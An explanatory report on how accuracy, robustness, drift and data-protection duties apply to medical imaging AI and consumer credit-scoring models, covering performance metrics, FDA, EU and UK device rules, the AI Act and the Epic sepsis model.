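# Accuracy, robustness and data-protection duties for medical AI and consumer credit scoring

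## What do these systems do, and what do accuracy, robustness and data protection mean?

Hospitals use software to look for signs of disease in medical images, and lenders use software to estimate whether a borrower will repay. Both kinds of software usually use a statistical model, which a developer fits to past cases with known outcomes and then applies to new people. Errors can leave a tumour untreated or prevent a solvent person from getting credit. The medical and financial records involved are also among the most sensitive that organisations keep.

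Several bodies of law therefore apply at once. Product-safety rules cover medical devices, and consumer-protection rules cover credit. Data-protection law governs how organisations collect, use, share, secure and correct information about identifiable people. Its best-known statutes are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both medical AI and credit scoring. Before then, *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) found that device law and the GDPR already required safety, robustness and privacy in medical software, though how much they required was often unclear. Most of these laws contain some duty of accuracy, but the word does not mean the same thing in all of them.

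### One scan and one loan application

In a hypothetical hospital, a patient with a persistent cough has a chest X-ray. The hospital's image archive automatically sends a copy to servers run by the company that sells the X-ray reading tool. The model there checks the image for nodules, fluid, a collapsed lung and other abnormalities, and sends back a marked-up copy. A radiologist looks at both versions and writes the report, and a doctor decides whether the patient needs a CT scan.

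Five English hospital trusts worked in much this way during a trial that Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. The trusts pseudonymised each image, replacing the patient's identity with a code, before sending it to a cloud-based tool. On randomly chosen days, the tool also moved suspicious images up the reading queue. This cut the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis hardly changed (44 days against 46). The researchers think this was probably because the hospitals lacked the capacity to act on the faster reports.

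In a hypothetical credit-scoring case, an applicant sends an online lender proof of income, tax information, a list of debts and assets, a household budget and the purpose of the loan. The lender adds a file from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories. Its model, running on a cloud provider's computers, uses all this to estimate a probability of default, say 4%, which the lender may convert into a credit score. The lender makes an offer if the probability is below a cut-off and refuses otherwise, perhaps without any employee having looked at the file.

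*A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026) follows European banking guidelines in defining default as falling more than 90 days behind on a material debt, or as bankruptcy, a write-off or another clear sign that the borrower is unable to pay. Its models predict whether a borrower will default within 12 months. The study covers existing customers of the Danish lender Nykredit, each with at least a year of loan history. An online lender knows much less about a new applicant, so these results probably overstate how well it could predict default.

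### How often is the model right?

Both models give each person a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a warning. Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag. Lowering the threshold usually raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

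Hospitals in Greater Manchester faced this choice when they configured a chest X-ray tool that can detect 124 findings. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) report in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* that prioritising 18 of the findings gave a sensitivity of 90.8% and a specificity of 90.0% for lung cancer. With 41 findings prioritised, the same software reached a sensitivity of 97.3%, but its specificity fell to 62.7% and it would have flagged 38% of all X-rays.

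Neither measure answers the patient's question, which is how likely a flag is to be right. That depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 2% of patients have the disease. Of 1,000 patients, 20 are ill, and the test flags 18 of them. The other 980 are healthy, and the test wrongly flags 98. So 116 people get a positive result and 18 of them are ill:

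18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 15.5%

This share is the precision, or positive predictive value. A positive result still raises the patient's risk from 2% to 15.5%, which may well justify a CT scan but hardly an operation. A negative result is right 99.8% of the time (882 of 884). Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are right, is 90%, but a useless test that declared everybody healthy would score 98%. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that an app that never detected it could score about as well.

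The Manchester figures come close to the worked example. With 18 findings selected, only 8.4% of flags would have pointed to lung cancer. That number is partly modelled, because Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% of the X-rays showed a detectable cancer instead of following up each patient. They also measured sensitivity only on cancers where the original report had already noted an abnormality, and two of them list technology suppliers as their affiliation. The arithmetic would still hold with less favourable inputs. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) checked a different tool against CT scans. For a collapsed lung, present in 2.2% of the patients, the tool reached 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and 48% of its positive results were right. When a condition is rare, most of the gain in precision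 comes from reducing false alarms.

Loan default is often more common than lung cancer, so a lender's warnings are more likely to be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. *PDx* (2025), a study of digital lending, gives a bad-loan rate of 18.6% in one set of peer-to-peer loans and 5.5% in a set of small-business loans. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be right in about 67% of its warnings at the first rate and 34% at the second. At the second rate, about two out of three people the lender rejected because of a warning would have repaid. Lenders had already screened these borrowers, so the rate among all applicants is probably higher. A hospital can usually identify a false alarm with a CT scan, but a lender can't observe whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

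Credit modellers mostly quote a different figure, the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Brunholm and colleagues' preferred model reached 0.90, against 0.89 for logistic regression, the simple method that remains the industry standard. Some lenders instead quote the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus one, or 0.80 for the preferred model. An AUC of 0.90 is weaker than it may sound, because it corresponds to about 82% sensitivity at 82% specificity if the scores of defaulters and repayers follow two bell curves of equal width.

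AUC also ignores the size of the probabilities. If a model halved every borrower's predicted risk, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a lender that set its interest rates by those probabilities would lose money. Calibration protects against this by requiring predicted risks to match observed default rates, so about 5% of borrowers with a predicted risk of 5% should default. *CredWise* (2026), which describes a credit-assessment system, reports that adjusting a model's probabilities without altering the underlying model cut the average gap between predicted and observed default rates from about 29 percentage points to 6. The Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, also improved, from 0.216 to 0.127. It is a less direct test of calibration because, as *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) notes, it also reflects other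 aspects of performance.

A buyer cannot always run these checks. Basar and colleagues had only yes-or-no outputs at the manufacturer's fixed threshold, so they could not compute AUC or calibration. Every one of these measures also requires someone to decide what the right answer was. In the English trial, expert reviewers judged 5,783 of the tool's nodule flags to be false, but doctors later diagnosed 150 lung cancers within that group, so some of those flags may have been right, or right by luck.

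### Correct facts and correct predictions

So far, accuracy has meant the accuracy of a model. Data-protection and credit-reporting law also use the word for the accuracy of data, meaning whether the facts on file about a person are true and up to date. In *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), the British data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls the accuracy of a model "statistical accuracy" to distinguish the two.

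Data accuracy and prediction accuracy can fail separately. If a credit bureau lists a settled debt as unpaid, even an excellent model will produce a bad score. Likewise, a hospital could send a good model an X-ray filed under the wrong patient's name. If every entry in a credit file is correct and the model predicts a 4% risk of default, the borrower may still default.

The two senses of accuracy overlap in practice, at least in Britain. A prediction about an identifiable person is itself personal data. The ICO says such predictions need not be right every time, but organisations should record them as statistically informed guesses, not facts. It also expects the system to be accurate enough for its purpose, because acting on poor predictions may be unfair to the people concerned.

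### When conditions are worse than in the test

Robustness is how well performance holds up outside the conditions of the test. In ordinary use the word covers three kinds of trouble.

One is noise, such as blurred images, missing fields or stray marks. Petersen and colleagues cite a melanoma system whose results changed when surgeons had drawn on the skin. Bank data can be noisy too. Nykredit processes planned payments in batches between 2 and 4 a.m., with outgoing payments before incoming ones, so a healthy account can look deeply overdrawn for an hour or two. Brunholm and colleagues avoided this problem by reading balances only at the end of each banking day.

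Another is a change in conditions, from place to place or over time. Petersen and colleagues describe a hip-fracture system that relied mainly on patient traits and hospital routines, and very little on the X-ray itself. Shortcuts that work at one hospital may fail at another. Across the four hospitals in Basar and colleagues' study, sensitivity for lung nodules ranged from 58% to 83%, and precision from 13% to 69%. Some of the spread in precision again comes from different base rates, since nodules were nearly five times as common at one hospital as at another, and one site had only eight cases.

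Change over time is called drift. The models that Brunholm and colleagues fitted to data from 2017 to 2019 performed almost as well on borrowers from 2021 to 2024, with the best model's AUC falling from 0.90 to 0.89. But precision, the share of warnings that are correct, can change even when the ranking of borrowers stays stable. In the *PDx* peer-to-peer data, the bad-loan rate was 18.6% in the training set and 11.8% in the production set. If sensitivity and specificity were both fixed at 90%, that difference alone would lower precision from 67% to 55%.

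People can also attack these systems deliberately. An attacker might alter an image too slightly for any radiologist to notice but enough to flip the tool's result, or might add false examples to the training data. A loan applicant can try a cruder method, such as moving borrowed money into an account just before applying. The ICO treats the milder form of this, where people adapt their behaviour to the system, as one cause of drift.

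### Who is responsible, and whose computers are they?

Under the GDPR, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The hospital is the controller of its patient's X-ray. The tool's vendor is a processor as long as it only analyses the image on the hospital's instructions. If the vendor decides to keep the image to train its next product, it becomes a controller for that use.

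California's nearest equivalents are the "business" and the "service provider". A business is a for-profit company that exceeds certain thresholds of revenue or data volume and decides why and how to use Californians' personal information. A service provider works for a business under a contract that restricts what the provider may do with the information. The online lender would be a business, and its cloud host would be a service provider.

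The AI Act instead bases the roles on the product. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and a deployer uses it. The hospital is only a deployer, while a lender that builds its own scoring model is both.

How much any of these parties can control depends on what it rents. Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, set out the three standard kinds of service:

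- With rented machines (infrastructure as a service), the customer gets computing power and storage and controls everything it installs, including the operating system.
- With a rented platform (platform as a service), the customer controls its own application and perhaps some settings. The cloud company runs what lies underneath.
- With finished software (software as a service), the customer uses the supplier's application over the network and controls at most a few settings.

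The lender puts its own model on a rented platform. The hospital buys finished software from a vendor that rents machines from a large cloud company, so the patient's image passes through two firms. The hospital could run a model on its own servers, but *Clinical AI in Radiology* points out that it would then have to buy the hardware and maintain the updates itself, whereas cloud customers always have the latest version. This means the version a hospital tested may not be the one it uses a month later. Woznitza and colleagues kept their tool unchanged throughout the trial for consistency.

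### Which rules apply to which case?

The table lists the main laws and guidance for medical AI and consumer credit scoring. Organisations must obey the laws, but they may comply in ways other than those a regulator recommends in its guidance. The AI Act treats both uses as high-risk. Its duties for high-risk systems are law but do not apply yet, because an amending regulation postponed them to the dates shown. The National Law Review reports that this regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, and the law firm COBALT lists the dates for creditworthiness assessment and medical devices.

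| Regime | Status | Hospital's imaging tool | Lender's scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Law | Safety and performance, before and after sale | Not covered |
| US device law, enforced by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Law | Safety and effectiveness | Not covered |
| FDA documents on AI devices | Guidance | How to show and maintain performance | Not covered |
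| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, from 2 August 2028 | The same, from 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR and its UK version | Law | Accuracy of data, security, limits on automated decisions | The same |
| ICO pages on AI | Guidance (UK, under review) | Model accurate enough for its purpose | The same |
| Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (US) | Law | Privacy and security of patient records | Not normally covered |
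| CCPA and its regulations | Law | Most patient records exempt | Data protection and automated decisions, with exemptions for some financial data |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Law | Not covered | Accuracy of data in credit reports |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Law | Not covered | No discrimination; reasons for a refusal |

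## What must a maker show before selling an AI medical device?

In the United States, what a maker must show depends first on whether the software is legally a medical device. If it is, the maker usually has to give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective before the first sale. The maker can sell other software without FDA review, whatever its error rate.

### When is software a device?

Software is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, however, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals decide what to do about a patient. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the four criteria that a program must meet to qualify:

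- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as an electrocardiogram.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published treatment guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient or a carer.
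- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The hospital's X-ray tool analyses an image, so it is a device whatever else it does. The FDA gives the example of a program that takes a radiologist's findings and drafts a summary, with a suggested diagnosis, for a professional to revise. The FDA does not intend to apply the device rules to that program, but it would if the program also analysed the image.

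The drafting program benefits from a change in FDA policy. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software was exempt only if it offered a list of options, so a program that gave a single answer was a device. The FDA still holds that a specific diagnosis or instruction goes beyond supporting a professional's judgement. But it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single answer if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. The FDA published the new policy on 6 January 2026 and replaced the document with another version on 29 January.

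Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), two specialists in device regulation, point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that single-answer software therefore remains a device in law. The FDA has chosen not to regulate it, but can reverse that decision. The boundary is also unclear in places. A program can escape review if it predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. The FDA does not say where the line falls between the two.

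The case for the change is that the old rule encouraged bad design. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), critics argued that it made developers add artificial options even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best treatment. Inferior options do not make the software more accurate, and they may distract a busy doctor from the right one.

The main objection to the FDA's changes is that nobody outside the company has to check the answer. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if the maker has not validated them properly. They also find it unusual that the FDA made the changes without seeking public comment.

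The FDA exempts some software from review on the assumption that doctors given enough information will catch its mistakes. It recommends that makers describe their data, methods and validation results so that a professional can judge each recommendation. Software for urgent decisions stays under review because a professional would have little time to check it and might simply trust it, a tendency known as automation bias. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the FDA supports this concern with a single article from 2004, published by an aeronautics institute. That is thin support for a rule about doctors, but the FDA also offers little evidence that well-informed doctors will catch mistakes.

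### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Most AI devices so far have been in Class II. A maker whose device needs review before sale has three main routes. The shares in the table cover the 691 AI devices on the FDA's list in October 2023.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show | Share of AI devices |
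|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | A comparable device is already legally on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to that device | 96.7% |
| De Novo request | The device is new in kind, with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given the controls for its type | 2.9% |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | The device is high-risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from the device's own clinical studies | 0.4% |

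For a 510(k), the maker compares the new device with an older one, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and either the same technological characteristics or differences that raise no new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness. The maker of an X-ray tool would typically run it on stored images with known answers and compare the results with the predicate's. The maker would not normally have to show that patients live longer or get treated sooner. It could therefore get clearance without finding out whether faster reports speed up diagnosis, and in the English trial they hardly did.

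A device authorized through De Novo can serve as a predicate for later products. In 2018 the FDA granted Viz.ai's De Novo request for software that alerts specialists to suspected strokes on CT scans. The decision created a new device type with its own "special controls", including performance testing. Makers of other triage software, such as tools that move suspicious X-rays up the reading queue, can now file a 510(k) and use an earlier triage product as the predicate.

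The FDA's public list of AI devices contained 1,614 entries when the agency updated it on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Of these, 42 date from 1995 to 2015 and 335 from 2025 alone. Three-quarters of the 181 authorisations in the first half of 2026 were in radiology. The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms.

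IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 AI medical devices. Data from a randomised trial were reported for 1.6% of them, and patients' health outcomes for fewer than 1%. The public summaries leave out most of what makers submit, so the true shares may be higher. A device without a randomised trial may still be accurate, since a study on stored images can measure sensitivity and specificity well, but such a study can't show whether using the device in a hospital will improve care.

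Some of these devices could face even less review in future. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, notes that the FDA can exempt types of Class II device from 510(k) notification and had considered doing so for several kinds of radiology AI.

### What would count as good evidence?

The "substantial equivalence" standard gives little direction on how to test a model. The most detailed general advice is in the draft guidance announced in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which covers what a maker should put in its application and how it should design, develop and maintain the device.

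The FDA recommends that makers keep test data separate from the data they used to develop the model. A model can memorise quirks of its training cases, so testing it on the same cases would inflate its score. Splitting images at random does not fully separate the data, because some of a patient's X-rays may go into the training set and others into the test set. Images from the same hospital also reflect the same equipment and practices, so testing at hospitals that supplied no training data is a stricter check.

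The test data should also represent the people and places for which the maker intends the device, including age, sex, race and ethnicity, disease severity, and imaging equipment. In Basar and colleagues' study, sensitivity for lung nodules varied so much between the four hospitals that a test at only the best one would have led buyers to expect far too much.

A device can perform well on average but poorly in one group, so the FDA also wants results for relevant subgroups, with a measure of uncertainty such as a confidence interval. Suppose an X-ray tool finds 180 of 200 cancers in a test. Its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. If 20 of those cancers were in patients under 50 and the tool found 18, its sensitivity in that group is also 90%. But the interval is about 70% to 97%, so the maker can't rule out that the tool misses three in ten cancers in younger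 patients.

Narrowing that range takes many more cases. If 2% of patients have cancer, a maker needs about 10,000 X-rays to collect 200 cancers. Makers therefore often add images of diseased patients to the test. This is a reasonable way to measure sensitivity, but it makes the share of warnings that are correct look much higher than it will be in ordinary use.

Finally, the label should state that the device uses AI and explain what goes into the model, what comes out and how the output fits into users' work. It should also describe the development and test data, the results and the known limitations. The FDA suggests a "model card", a short standard summary, as one way to present this. A hospital could use the card to check whether the maker tested the device on patients like its own.

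The FDA has not finalised the draft, and even a final version would not be binding. The agency took comments until April 2025, and the RAPS article *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* reports that two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, wanted the draft to distinguish between complex and simple AI. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed finalising the draft only on the B-list, for documents that the agency will publish if resources permit. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

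### Security for connected devices

Cybersecurity requirements, by contrast, are statutory. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. A cloud-connected X-ray tool fits this description.

The maker must design and maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. Its application must include a plan to monitor and fix vulnerabilities after sale, and a way for outsiders to report them. The maker must also supply patches, on a regular schedule for ordinary weaknesses and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. It must also provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including open-source ones. If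 someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, the list shows which devices contain it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA issued final guidance on device cybersecurity in February 2026, which partly covers these duties.

The words "related systems" matter for cloud tools, because a secure program is of little use if an intruder can take over the server that updates it. But section 524B sets no standard for how well the model itself must cope with a manipulated image. An X-ray altered before it reached the tool could still produce a wrong result on a secure server. Makers have to address manipulated images in their risk analysis and testing.

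### What about generative AI?

An X-ray model has a fixed set of possible findings, so a maker can test each one. A generative model, which produces text or images, can answer almost any question and may answer the same one differently each time, so no test set could cover all its possible conversations.

Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device yet. MedTech Dive wrote in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) counts one, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps makers win clearance, also says that UpDoc has a conversational interface but follows a fixed protocol internally, so the disagreement may be about whether to call it a generative AI device.

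In August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper on how to assess medical devices that use generative AI. The agency says on its web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither draft guidance nor a change of policy, and that it does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

The paper would rate each function of a device by what it does and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. What a function does ranges from giving general information, to directing someone towards an action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. Innolitics reports that the FDA considers suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy low-risk, but considers advising a person with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department high-risk, even though the software only gives advice. Among functions that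 act alone, the FDA considers prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

Adding "talk to your doctor" to firm advice would not make it less directive. The FDA counts needless escalation as a harm, so sending everybody to hospital would not be a safe strategy either. The Manchester hospitals faced the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms with their X-ray tool.

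The FDA might want more evidence for higher-risk devices. It compares the process to how medicine assesses doctors, who pass standard exams and then work under supervision without meeting every possible case. A maker would first run the finished product through large sets of test questions. To check robustness, it would repeat and rephrase questions, change the order of the inputs and hold long conversations with the product. Other tests would check whether the product recognises emergencies, indicates when its answers are uncertain and performs equally well for people with different dialects or levels of literacy.

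The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It might run the product on past patients' data, or alongside doctors who can't see its answers. Riskier products might need tests with trained actors posing as patients, or a prospective study with real patients.

The most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also has a commercial interest, since its clients would pay less before earning any revenue. The main weakness is that monitoring finds errors only after patients have encountered them, and only if somebody learns the right answer. For example, a chatbot that wrongly reassures a person at home may leave no record of the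 mistake.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports the two axes only as a guide to managing risk and gathering evidence, not as a new classification system. It also asks for objective criteria for placing a product on each axis. This is a fair request, because two makers might otherwise describe similar products differently. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) makes the related criticism that the FDA's paper does not explain how the axes relate to Classes I, II and III.

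Products for patients are another point of dispute. The FDA suggests they may deserve a higher risk rating, because patients often can't tell when an answer is wrong. The Chamber of Commerce replies that a tool which prepares questions for a future appointment is much safer than one that recommends changing a dose today. Both positions depend on whether a qualified person sees the output before anyone acts on it.

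Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own products. But many device makers will build on another company's general-purpose model and may know little about how it was trained. The FDA says the device maker must evaluate the finished product. Covington explains that the model's developer could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA and let device makers cite it. It is unclear why a developer with many other customers would do this.

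### How do Europe and Britain compare?

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has no equivalent of the American exemption for decision support. In a 2017 case about prescribing software from Philips, the EU's Court of Justice held that a program is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. The court was applying the directive that preceded the MDR, but the EU still follows this approach. By contrast, the US FDA gives drug-interaction alerts as an example of what exempt software can do.

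The MDR also classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if the decision could lead to surgery or a serious decline in health, and in Class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national authority) must assess the maker's evidence or quality system before sale. This requirement also helps determine whether the AI Act treats the device as high-risk.

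Annex I of the MDR requires every device to perform as its maker intends, with benefits that outweigh its risks. Diagnostic devices must have "sufficient accuracy, precision and stability" for their purpose, and the maker must state the limits of accuracy. (Precision here means that repeated measurements agree, not that warnings are usually correct.) Software must be designed for "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. The maker must take steps in advance to reduce any risk or loss of performance that a single fault would cause.

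None of these provisions sets a minimum sensitivity or specificity. The maker decides what performance to claim, explains why it is good enough given the state of the art, and supplies clinical evidence. The maker of an X-ray tool would have to show that the findings matter for diagnosing disease, that the software detects them correctly, and that the results hold up in the intended patients. A maker can rely on clinical data from another company's device only if the two devices are equivalent and it has sufficient access to the data. This is stricter than the 510(k) process, which lets a maker compare its product with a competitor's without seeing the competitor's files.

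Most X-ray models are easily repeatable because they give the same output whenever they receive the same image. This doesn't make them robust, because a second X-ray of the same patient, taken at a slightly different angle, may produce a different result. Repeatability is harder for a chatbot, which may answer the same question in different words. Since the MDR ties repeatability to intended use, a maker could argue that the wording may vary as long as the medical content does not. It would then need to show that the content is stable, for example by repeating and rephrasing questions, much as the FDA's paper proposes.

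Britain's device law, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, is still based on the EU's older directives. Those directives already required repeatability, reliability and performance from software, but they put many standalone programs in the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own products. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has said it wants to move many of these programs into higher classes. In its AI Airlock scheme, companies and officials test how existing rules work for new AI products. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British regulators were still discussing in October 2026 what a better framework for generative AI would look like.

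## Does an AI medical device stay accurate after it is sold?

An AI device can become less accurate even if its maker never changes it, because scanners, patients and medical practice change. A new scanner may produce sharper images that the model systematically scores higher. The mix of patients may change if a nearby emergency department closes. Doctors may start ordering X-rays for milder symptoms, which lowers the tool's precision because a smaller share of the patients are ill.

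An AI medical device's accuracy can change quickly after it is sold. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Wong and colleagues (2021) studied a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. As the pandemic began, daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts were probably correct, because the remaining patients were sicker and COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but alert counts alone can't distinguish correct alerts from false ones.

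### How would a hospital notice?

Suppose the hospital's X-ray tool gives each image a probability of disease. The hospital follows up 1,000 patients before it replaces its X-ray machine and 1,000 afterwards, and finds that 51 patients in each group have the disease.

| Predicted risk | Patients, old machine | Of whom ill | Patients, new machine | Of whom ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 600 | 11 |
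| 10% | 150 | 15 | 300 | 18 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 100 | 22 |

With the old machine, the predictions add up to 51 cases (2% of 800, plus 10% of 150, plus 40% of 50), which matches the actual number. With the new machine, they add up to 82, and a score of 40% now corresponds to a risk of 22%. Chance would typically move the total by about 8, so it is very unlikely to explain a gap of 31.

If the tool flags every image with a score of 10% or more, it now flags 400 patients instead of 200, and the share of flags that are correct falls from 17.5% to 10%. Sensitivity rises from 69% to 78%, so a hospital that counted only missed cases would think the tool had improved.

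The hospital could see the doubling in flags within days, but finding the cause would take longer because the hospital would need to know which patients were really ill. Drift would be harder to catch if the new machine lowered the scores, because doctors would send fewer patients for CT scans and some missed cancers might not surface for a year or more. To find them sooner, the hospital would have to check a random sample of the images that the tool did not flag. A small clinic might not be able to detect drift in either direction. With 100 X-rays instead of 1,000, the same drift would produce about 8 expected cases and 5 real ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

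The radiologist who reads every image is a further safeguard, but how well this works is unknown. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) covers a talk by Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a non-profit that investigates problems with medical technology. Schabacker doubted that a nominal human review gives much protection, since a hospital can require one without knowing how often reviewers catch serious errors. He also urged hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to take a failing tool out of use.

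### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known outside test of a medical model examined the same sepsis software, which Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, had sold to hundreds of American hospitals. In a second 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

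Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they rely on it. The two sides also defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap. The study is stronger evidence that the model transferred poorly to a new hospital than that it became less accurate over time, because nobody had shown that it ever worked better at Michigan.

A later Michigan study suggests another reason, which is that the model had been picking up doctors' own suspicions of sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the model did about as well as guessing.

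In October 2022 Casey Ross reported in the health publication STAT that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. Epic made the model rely less on doctors' antibiotic orders, adopted a more common definition of sepsis and recommended that each hospital train the model on its own data. The original had reached patients without FDA review. In its 2022 guidance on decision support, the FDA made clear that it regards software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, and in 2024 it authorised an AI sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis.

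### How can a maker update a model?

A maker that discovers drift will often want to retrain its model. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) explain in *FDA Oversight* that the FDA designed its rules for devices that stay the same. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission.

In December 2022 Congress allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the listed changes without asking the FDA again. The FDA's current advice on writing a plan is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The FDA issued it on 18 August 2025, after an earlier version in December 2024, according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025). A plan has three parts.

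**The description of modifications** lists what the maker intends to change. The FDA wants a small number of changes, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include raising sensitivity by retraining on new data, accepting images from additional scanners, and improving results in a group of patients for whom the maker had too little data. The maker also states how often it will update the device, whether a person or the software will make the change, and whether all hospitals will get the same version. The FDA will consider automatic updates, but suggests that makers limit how much these can alter the device.

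**The modification protocol** explains how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. The maker keeps test data separate from training data, as it does before the first sale. It also states in advance what will trigger retraining, such as a measured drift in the data, and what results a new version must achieve. In one of the FDA's examples, a new version of a patient monitor must give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original's.

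Comparing each version with the original matters because small losses can add up. If each version only had to come within two percentage points of the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points without any of them failing a test. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one. If a version misses its target because of the change itself, the maker should record the failure and not release that version.

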